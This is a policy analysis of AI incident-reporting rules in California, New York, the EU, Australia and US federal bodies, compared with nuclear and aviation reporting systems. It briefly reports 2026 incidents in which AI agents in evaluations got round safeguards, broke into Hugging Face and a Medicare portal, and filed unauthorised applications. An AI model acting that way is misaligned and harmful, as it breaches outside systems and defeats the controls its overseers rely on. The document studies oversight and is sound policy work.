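Under the House bill, OpenAI would very likely have owed a report if the Commerce Department had designated the models as covered. The agents got round safeguards and obtained unauthorised access, which fits the bill's first category. Their use of previously unknown software flaws suggests that the category for cyber capabilities applies too. The bill exempts behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The incident probably does not meet the first condition, because OpenAI had asked for hacking inside the test, not for an attack on Hugging Face.

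In the EU AI Act, Article 55 fits this case much better than Article 73, which does not apply because a general-purpose model in a hacking test is not a high-risk system. The Code of Practice lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a signatory must report within five days. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that does not settle whether the law required it to, since a company can also notify as a precaution.

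Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force. If New York's definition closely follows California's, whether the incident must be reported there would again depend on the deception category.

The incident met every element of the federal guidance's definition of a control incident, because the agents' actions were significant, nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, and they compromised the controls that kept the test closed. However, the guidance came out three months after the incident and doesn't require anyone to report.

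The attack fell below California's reporting threshold, but on 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replies that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations yet. Still, it is odd that the state considered the attack dangerous enough to sue over when its own AI safety law did not require anyone to report it.

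State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposes requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would meet that description, which doesn't require physical injury. But the quoted passage covers only monitoring, so it would need a matching duty to report what developers find. It would also leave out an agent that takes over only its own developer's systems.

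### How wide the trigger should be

The case for a wide reporting trigger is that milder incidents often precede serious ones. OpenAI staff traced activity leading up to the July attack back to May. A report on that activity might have prompted someone to close the test environment, if the recipient had recognised that the activity was important.

GovAI's September brief favours a wide trigger, as part of seven recommendations to policymakers:

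1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

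In California, the second recommendation would achieve little unless the harm requirement also changed. SB 53 already anticipates incidents from internal use, and its reporting form must include a question about them. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting requirement mainly because it caused no death or injury. Attribution would have helped Hugging Face directly, since it knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose agent it was.

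Preserving data is more urgent than it may look. TechRadar's contributor points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The State Department learned of the May visa application at least 130 days after it was filed. By then, a victim that keeps logs for only 90 days would have deleted its side of the evidence.

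One good argument against requiring near-miss reports is that the term has no settled definition. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real found it unclear in cybersecurity and proposed four categories, based on whether a human or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. Developers facing penalties need a firmer definition than that. Another good argument is that the benefit is unproven. Woodier's review of other industries found limited evidence that learning from near misses had improved safety.

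Volume is the most practical worry. A TechRadar contributor counted roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. That is about one every three working days, which a small office could read. If near misses also had to be reported and were 300 times as common, the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite, the same office would receive about 9,000 reports over that period, or some 100 per working day. The ratio comes from other industries and could be far off for AI agents, but even a tenth as many reports would mean sorting through ten a day to find the serious cases.

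The House bill's first category could cause such a flood of reports, because it covers attempts to get round safeguards and sets no minimum severity. An agent that tries a forbidden command, is blocked and gives up has arguably made such an attempt, and large developers run enough agents for this to happen constantly. The bill's near-miss clause would probably not cause the same problem, because it requires both a serious risk and a failure of the developer's safeguards.

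A wide trigger can also penalise careful developers. A company with good monitors finds and reports more near misses, so it looks more dangerous than a competitor that barely checks. The careful company may respond by logging less. Recipients should therefore avoid ranking companies by their number of reports, or at least ask how many runs each company monitored.

These objections apply to requiring a separate report on every near miss, but much less to collecting near misses in some form. A workable rule would require a prompt report whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, defeats its monitoring, or avoids causing serious harm only by luck. Every three months, developers could also send counts and short descriptions of the attempts their safeguards blocked. Large developers must already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal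 use, by default every three months, and could include this information in them.

### When the clock starts

A deadline could run from the day the incident happens, the day the developer discovers it, or the day the developer confirms what happened. Counting from the incident would be unworkable. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, so a 15-day deadline would have passed on 4 July, weeks before the company recorded the breach.

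If the clock starts only when an incident is confirmed, a developer can delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. California leaves some room for this by counting from "discovering the critical safety incident", since a company might say that it had discovered strange activity but not yet that the activity met the legal definition. The House bill closes most of that gap by starting the clock once the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Article 73 similarly requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with the 15 days as an outer limit.

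The next table applies three deadlines to incidents from 2026, counting from the date the developer detected each one and assuming the incident met the trigger. The last column shows when the affected party first received notice, because most of the developers' notices to governments are undated.

| Incident | Detected | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August | 20 July |
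| Anthropic's three organisations | 24 July | 27 July | 31 July | 8 August | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 15 August | 19 August | 27 August | 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 28 September | 1 October | 5 October | 13 October | 7 October |

OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would have missed all three deadlines. Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police would have met only the 15-day deadline. In the other two cases, the companies acted fast enough to meet all three, so a shorter limit would have changed little.

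None of these deadlines shortens the time before discovery, which was the longer delay in every case with complete dates. They may lengthen it slightly, because a developer that does not look for incidents will have fewer to report. This is the best argument for pairing a deadline with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI proposes for California. A legislature could also count the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident, but the recipient of the report would then need access to the logs to prove when that was.

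### What a report contains

A short deadline works only if the first report can be incomplete. The House bill would require an initial report within seven days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing, followed by supplements as the developer learns more and acts to reduce the risk. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's first email wrongly reassured the agency about its credentials, which shows why amendments should be compulsory.

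A report under SB 53 needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. A report under the House bill would include a description of the incident, the date it was discovered, any known or suspected cause (such as a software flaw or a failed safeguard), and the implications for national security or public safety.

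Neither list expressly asks for both the date of the incident and the date of its discovery. Without both, a recipient cannot work out how long the developer took to notice the incident, and so cannot tell whether poor monitoring or slow reporting caused a delay. Adding the missing date would take a developer almost no effort.

The first notice should also state whether the agent is still active, which outside systems it touched, and which credentials it may have taken, because victims need those facts before the analysis of causes is finished. Later reports can name the test, its version and its supplier, explain why the safeguards failed, and list each corrective action with an owner and a date. The Code also calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. For control incidents, the federal guidance recommends describing the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for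 them, as well as the systems it compromised.

A standard form would make reports from different companies comparable. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 asked for common formats and warned that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A final report should therefore list the logs, model versions and test environments that the developer has kept, and where an investigator can examine them.

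## Reporting to a government regulator

A regulator can require a developer to report an incident. Some can also read the developer's logs, order changes and stop dangerous work, but few of the public bodies that receive AI incident reports have all of those powers. In California and New York, the body that receives the reports mostly reads what developers send, and the attorney general has to go to court to seek a fine. The EU's AI Office can itself demand evidence from developers.

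| Recipient | Demand evidence | Order changes | Maximum fine | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No express power | No express power | $1 million per violation, through the Attorney General | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
| New York's DIGIT office | No express power in the reporting rules, but it can write regulations | No express power in the reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, through the Attorney General | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028; a list of registered developers |
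| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, including withdrawal from the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Australia's planned regulator | Independent checks of models | Not settled | "Significant", amount not settled | Not settled |

### California

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, also runs the reporting channel that SB 53 created. According to the Legislature's digest of the law, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office, and large developers must send it confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

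In July 2025 the California Legislature was considering a version of the bill in which the Attorney General ran the reporting channel (California Legislature, 2025). By September the job had moved to the emergency office, according to a later analysis for the Legislature. Developers may write more openly to an emergency office than to a prosecutor, but the difference could be small because the Attorney General still enforces the law.

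Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that being caught hiding it would cost the same $10 million plus the fine. Reporting would then save the company money only if the chance of being caught was above 91% with a $1 million fine, compared with 50% with the original $10 million fine.

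SB 53 gives the emergency office no express power to demand logs, inspect a developer or order a repair. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, points out that the office also lacks the broad rulemaking power of New York's regulator. The Attorney General can get documents through a lawsuit, such as the one he filed against OpenAI in November, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what an agent did.

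The office sends its yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few frontier developers and such a high reporting threshold, the office may have only one or two incidents to describe in a year. It would struggle to say anything useful about them without revealing which developers were involved.

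In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's light approach as a way to handle two risks. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. It relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and they want the state to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

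Verification is weak for incidents because a government office that cannot ask for logs can check a developer's report only against what a victim, an employee or a journalist happens to tell it.

California may strengthen SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom told two state agencies on 18 September to propose external safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, and wider reporting that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state released its recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) lists safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and ways for the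 state to respond to emergencies. These are proposals for legislation, so SB 53's reporting threshold will not change until lawmakers act.

### New York

New York chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to receive AI incident reports. The department has regulated banks' and insurers' cybersecurity for almost a decade, and its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will handle the reports. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when they must also start reporting incidents. If an incident threatens lives, the developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours and still report the incident to DIGIT.

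The New York State Senate's text of the act requires DIGIT to review every incident report from a developer and allows it to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. However, DIGIT must consider passing them to the Attorney General, so a developer's lawyers will probably assume that a prosecutor may read whatever the developer sends. The act also lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies, but its reporting section does not provide for warning other developers. They may have to wait for the yearly summary, which starts in 2028 and will not name the company involved.

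DIGIT's main advantage over California's office is that it can write regulations. It could probably use them to require more detailed reports, but it could not easily widen the list of reportable incidents, because the act defines them.

Every frontier developer must report, but the clause that sets the $1 million and $3 million fines covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would face no stated fine for failing to report.

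The office is still very small. Its first full-time employee, announced on 21 September, is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT should at least have a steady income, because large developers must share its running costs. It will also have help from an AI enforcement unit that the Attorney General set up on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

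### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its powers come from the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

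The Commission can also fine developers for withholding information or refusing access to a model. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the 3% cap is $300 million. If reporting costs that company $10 million, as in the California example, it saves money by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above about 3%. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which no company can know yet.

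The AI Office's powers have limits, and the Act does not oblige it to investigate after a report. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not necessarily stop its developer from testing it in California, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The office also has many other duties. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, and only some of them work on the safety of the most capable models.

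### Australia's planned regulator

Australia's government announced an AI safety regulator on 10 November in response to OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could penalise companies that break safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models.

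On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no reporting rule or start date. Accepting a recommendation to consider reporting commits the government to little, although the promise of a regulator goes further.

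The government will also consider six obligations for AI companies, which UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists, relaying the Guardian:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government promptly of incidents;
- allow independent assessments of models;
- publish safety frameworks;
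- respond to changes in standards and rules.

Officials will also consider recommendations for criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules, and for a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models. Such an offence would give developers a reason to prevent incidents, but it could also make it riskier for them to report incidents honestly.

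The government has not published the review's findings, and the Prime Minister suggested that national security was the reason. Services Australia helped carry out the review, even though it had itself been slow to read OpenAI's email about the breach. The Deputy Prime Minister said the review shows that the responsible agencies are among the best in the world. Without the findings, outsiders cannot check how closely the review examined the agencies' handling of the notice.

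A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), they include clear reporting deadlines, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, and more money for the AI Safety Institute. None of the recommendations is law yet.

### The federal position in the United States

Congress has not created a general duty to report AI incidents, and the White House has tried to do so through an announcement. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

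Anthropic's visa applications became public five days later. The Force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer). Stan quotes a further warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But the Force named no penalty and cited no statute. It has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

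Companies may comply anyway, because they want government contracts and favorable policy, and because the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the Force, has legal powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. Still, a developer that did not report an incident would not clearly have broken any federal rule on AI reporting.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked Michael to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. It also adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including model control and accountability, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Michael's department buys AI, so it could write reporting duties into its contracts without waiting for Congress, but the department may prefer to keep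 its suppliers' failures secret.

The Force has 120 days to send the President its recommendations, which makes them due on 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering making it mandatory. In an interview that MeriTalk also covered, Kupor said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce.

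The Justice Department's similarly named Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, has a different job. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, which do not include an AI agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative. More recently, the White House met AI companies again to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), published on 4 December, gives the dates set at the meeting for hiring auditors and convening an oversight committee, but these dates do not settle how companies will report incidents.

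A federal standard could take effect through state law. Both California's office and DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own, and developers can then follow it instead. In New York, a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks state law. So even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on developers that opt for it, if DIGIT designated it.

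### How nuclear plants report events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience with urgent reports from private companies. Its rules require a plant operator to call the NRC's 24-hour operations centre within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four hours of starting a shutdown that its licence requires. The operator has eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working. This can be a near miss, since the plant may never have needed the system.

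An operator can retract a notification if further analysis shows that the event did not qualify, which makes it easier to call before all the facts are known. For the more significant events, the operator also has 60 days to send a written report covering what happened and when, what caused it, how staff discovered it, similar past events at the plant, and corrective actions. This report is far more detailed than the "short and plain statement" that California and New York require.

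The NRC normally publishes these notifications within a few days, with the name of the plant. Its staff assess how serious the event was and either follow it up in routine inspections or send a special team.

The NRC can check what the operator tells it, because it normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The operator must give them the same access as regular employees have, and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, read the control room logs and look through the operator's list of faults. If that list contains an event that the operator should have reported, they have a good chance of noticing it.

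Inspectors also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy won't transfer, because we can learn from the reason it won't.

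The early phone call, the option to retract and the detailed written report could all transfer to AI fairly easily. Resident inspectors would be harder to transfer, because a reactor stays in one place and has a control room, whereas a developer's agents may be running in several data centres and in a contractor's test environment. To cover so many runs, an inspector at an AI company would need good search tools and access to all the logs, which would help much more than working on site.

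The NRC also has a power that the AI recipients lack, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without its licence. New York comes closest. A large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but filing one is much easier than proving to a regulator that a reactor is safe.

### What a regulator adds

A legal duty to report matters most when an incident is embarrassing and outsiders are unlikely to discover it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed such incidents voluntarily, but they might not always do so, and a legal duty also covers less willing developers. It also helps companies that would report anyway, because they have less to fear from disclosing a failure if their competitors must disclose theirs.

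A regulator that receives reports from every developer can also notice problems they share, such as a faulty test environment from the same contractor, and warn the contractor's other clients. A shared body without powers could do this too, but only a regulator could require the clients to answer.

A regulator's power to stop an activity is the hardest to replace. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody had been hurt. Of the recipients of AI incident reports, only the EU AI Office has anything comparable, and its clearest power applies to models on the European market. If an agent were still attacking other companies, California's emergency office could call the police or the developer, but SB 53 would not let it order the developer to stop the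 agent.

### Weaknesses and possible repairs

Fear of penalties can lead a company to let its lawyers write the report and disclose as little as the law allows. California and New York make this easy by requiring so little in a report. A regulator can specify the contents in detail, as the NRC does, and punish important omissions. New York could probably make most of these changes by regulation, while California would need a new law. Access to logs would still matter, because a regulator cannot tell from the report alone what the lawyers left out.

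Regulators may also lack staff who can understand the reports they receive. In 2025 the NRC had roughly 2,800 staff, while DIGIT hired its first full-time employee about three months before its first reports were due. The Australian Computer Society's chief executive asked about his government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Regulators have to compete for such staff with the companies they oversee. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

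A regulator can charge developers for the cost of regulation, as New York will, which helps it pay salaries. The NRC also gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Outside experts can help with difficult cases. Staff need little knowledge of machine learning to ask some of the most useful questions, such as which systems the agent reached, whether it took any credentials, and whether it is still running.

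A change of government can weaken even a regulator with skilled staff. The Super Intelligence Force depends entirely on a president who, Spangler reports, has called worst-case scenarios about AI a "hoax". A regulator backed by statute is safer but still vulnerable. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration's Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry* (2026) reports that in November the state's attorney general joined other states in opposing NRC proposals that they say would reduce its oversight of reactors and radioactive materials without good reason. Politicians can also come to support stronger oversight. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill requiring outside safety audits, but two years later he asked for similar measures.

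Lawmakers can protect a reporting channel somewhat by writing its duties into statute, funding it from fees and requiring it to publish regularly, which would make any decline in its work visible. A second regulator under a different government also gives some protection. If the federal government loses interest, California and New York can keep collecting reports, unless it stops them. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy, and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. If those laws were blocked before Congress passed a replacement, developers in the United States would have only the Force's announcement and whatever process Michael designs.

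When a company reports to several regulators, each may also learn about only some of its incidents. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack and Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agents had caused both incidents, so each regulator had reason to want the other's information. DIGIT has discretion to share reports with other governments, but its officials have little reason to do so if they don't know that another regulator is looking at the same developer.

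## Reporting to a shared body that cannot punish

A learning body has no power to punish, in the hope that people will report to it more frankly than they would to a regulator. Two American institutions have worked this way for decades. NASA collects reports from individual aviation workers and removes their names. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry founded and funds, sends teams into its members' plants to grade them.

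### How NASA handles aviation reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

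The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It pays for the programme but handed the reports to NASA, expecting that people would report more freely if the regulator never learned who they were. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it works:

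1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks the report for crimes and accidents. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days and decide how urgently to treat it.
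4. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
5. For reports that deserve fuller study, an analyst may phone the reporter to fill in gaps.
6. NASA returns the name strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.
7. The fully analysed reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

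NASA cannot correct a hazard itself, so an alert works only if its recipient acts. In 2023 an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport led the airport to promise a larger painted X on the pavement, closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to correct charts that disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so whoever receives an alert has to investigate first.

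### What reporters get in return

The FAA offers reporters two protections. It will not use a report filed with NASA, or anything derived from one, to take action against anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may also learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw the aircraft stray. The FAA can then still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

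- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident, and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who suspects that the FAA may already know therefore has a strong reason to file quickly. But the protection does not cover all unintentional conduct. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but was not "inadvertent" either, so the waiver did not apply.

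These conditions suit individuals better than companies. A careful pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a developer that runs thousands of agents might lose its protection after its first violation.

Reporters seem to trust the system. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody's confidentiality had been breached under NASA's management. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days. In April 2026 it received 9,881, half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 52 alerts, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). That is one alert for every 190 reports. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 reports a month for 2025.

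NASA says the reports contributed to the early development of collision-avoidance equipment and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The US nuclear industry founded INPO after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, though no law required it to. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counts 27 INPO members and calls the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but also gave it ample authority to press them to change.

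Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, outline INPO's method. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help but has the final say. It then sends a team to each plant for an intrusive review of its performance. Some of the reviewers are on loan from other plants, so they know the work and can bring ideas back to their own plants. The team looks for excellence, a higher standard than compliance with the regulator's rules. Afterwards, INPO briefs the company's chief executive.

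James Ellis, who used to run INPO, attributes its influence partly to blunt language, numerical grades, follow-up visits, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. INPO keeps its assessments confidential, which helps plants be open with reviewers but prevents the public from comparing plants.

INPO probably gets much of its influence from insurance. Devanney, a fierce critic of the nuclear regulator, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, effectively made the plants insure one another. He adds that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, plants have little real choice about joining. INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down, but a bad grade can still cost the plant money.

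INPO also passes operating experience between plants, so that one can learn from a fault at another. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place also describes INPO's continuous monitoring, accreditation and training courses. INPO depends much less than NASA does on people deciding to report, because its staff visit plants and look for problems themselves.

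After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. According to Petroleum News, the commission thought self-policing could work especially well in industries that are technically complex, need expert staff, and have large revenues that depend on the industry's safety record. It also warned that self-regulation has a "highly checkered history".

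### Regulators compared with other recipients

Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In these industries, regulators and other public recipients of incident reports tend to do different jobs.

| | Regulator | Public body without regulatory power |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reporters | Companies with a legal duty; also employees, users and the public | Companies or employees who volunteer |
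| Usual goal | Accountability | Learning |
| After a report | Audits, orders, penalties | Analysis and warnings |
| Main advantage | Can compel reports and repairs | Reporters trust it more |
| Main weakness | Fear of penalties; the agency may not want reports that reflect badly on it | Depends on others to report and to act |

Few systems pursue both goals, because a choice that helps one often harms the other. If a regulator invites voluntary reports and then fines the people who send them, the reports stop. Anonymity encourages frank reports but makes it hard for an investigator to ask follow-up questions or hold anyone responsible.

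Wei and Heim, however, also classify three voluntary programmes run by a regulator, the FAA, as learning systems. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) describes one of them, which lets airlines and aircraft manufacturers disclose their own apparent violations to the agency. So in aviation, NASA mainly receives reports from individuals about what went wrong around them, while companies report their own apparent violations to the FAA. A body that collected confidential reports from AI developers would therefore copy only part of NASA's system, because it would lack reports from individuals.

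A neutral recipient is not enough to make companies take part. NASA also runs the voluntary reporting system for railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies had joined. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think the aviation system did better partly because the FAA involved the industry early in the design.

### What AI developers share now

The closest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information. As of May 2026, six companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not among them. The Frontier Model Forum restricts sharing to three kinds of information:

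- flaws in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, monitoring, evaluations and incident response. The Forum has set up legal and technical protections for intellectual property. It reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the sharing was.

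The incidents of 2026 only partly fit these categories. An agent that breaks into another company reveals a dangerous capability, but the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment was a fault in a contractor's set-up, which is neither a flaw in a model nor an outside threat to one. Members also do not seem to have shared details well, since Anthropic misidentified the test that OpenAI's agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face. A short technical notice through the Forum would have prevented that mistake. The Forum wants to bring in more developers and explore sharing with governments, and it could add test environments to its list at the same time.

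The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in other industries already use such centres to exchange warnings about hackers. The proposed centre would share information about threats to the security of AI systems, so it would be better suited to dealing with attacks on those systems than attacks they carry out. Wei and Heim make a similar point about the plan's proposals on incident response.

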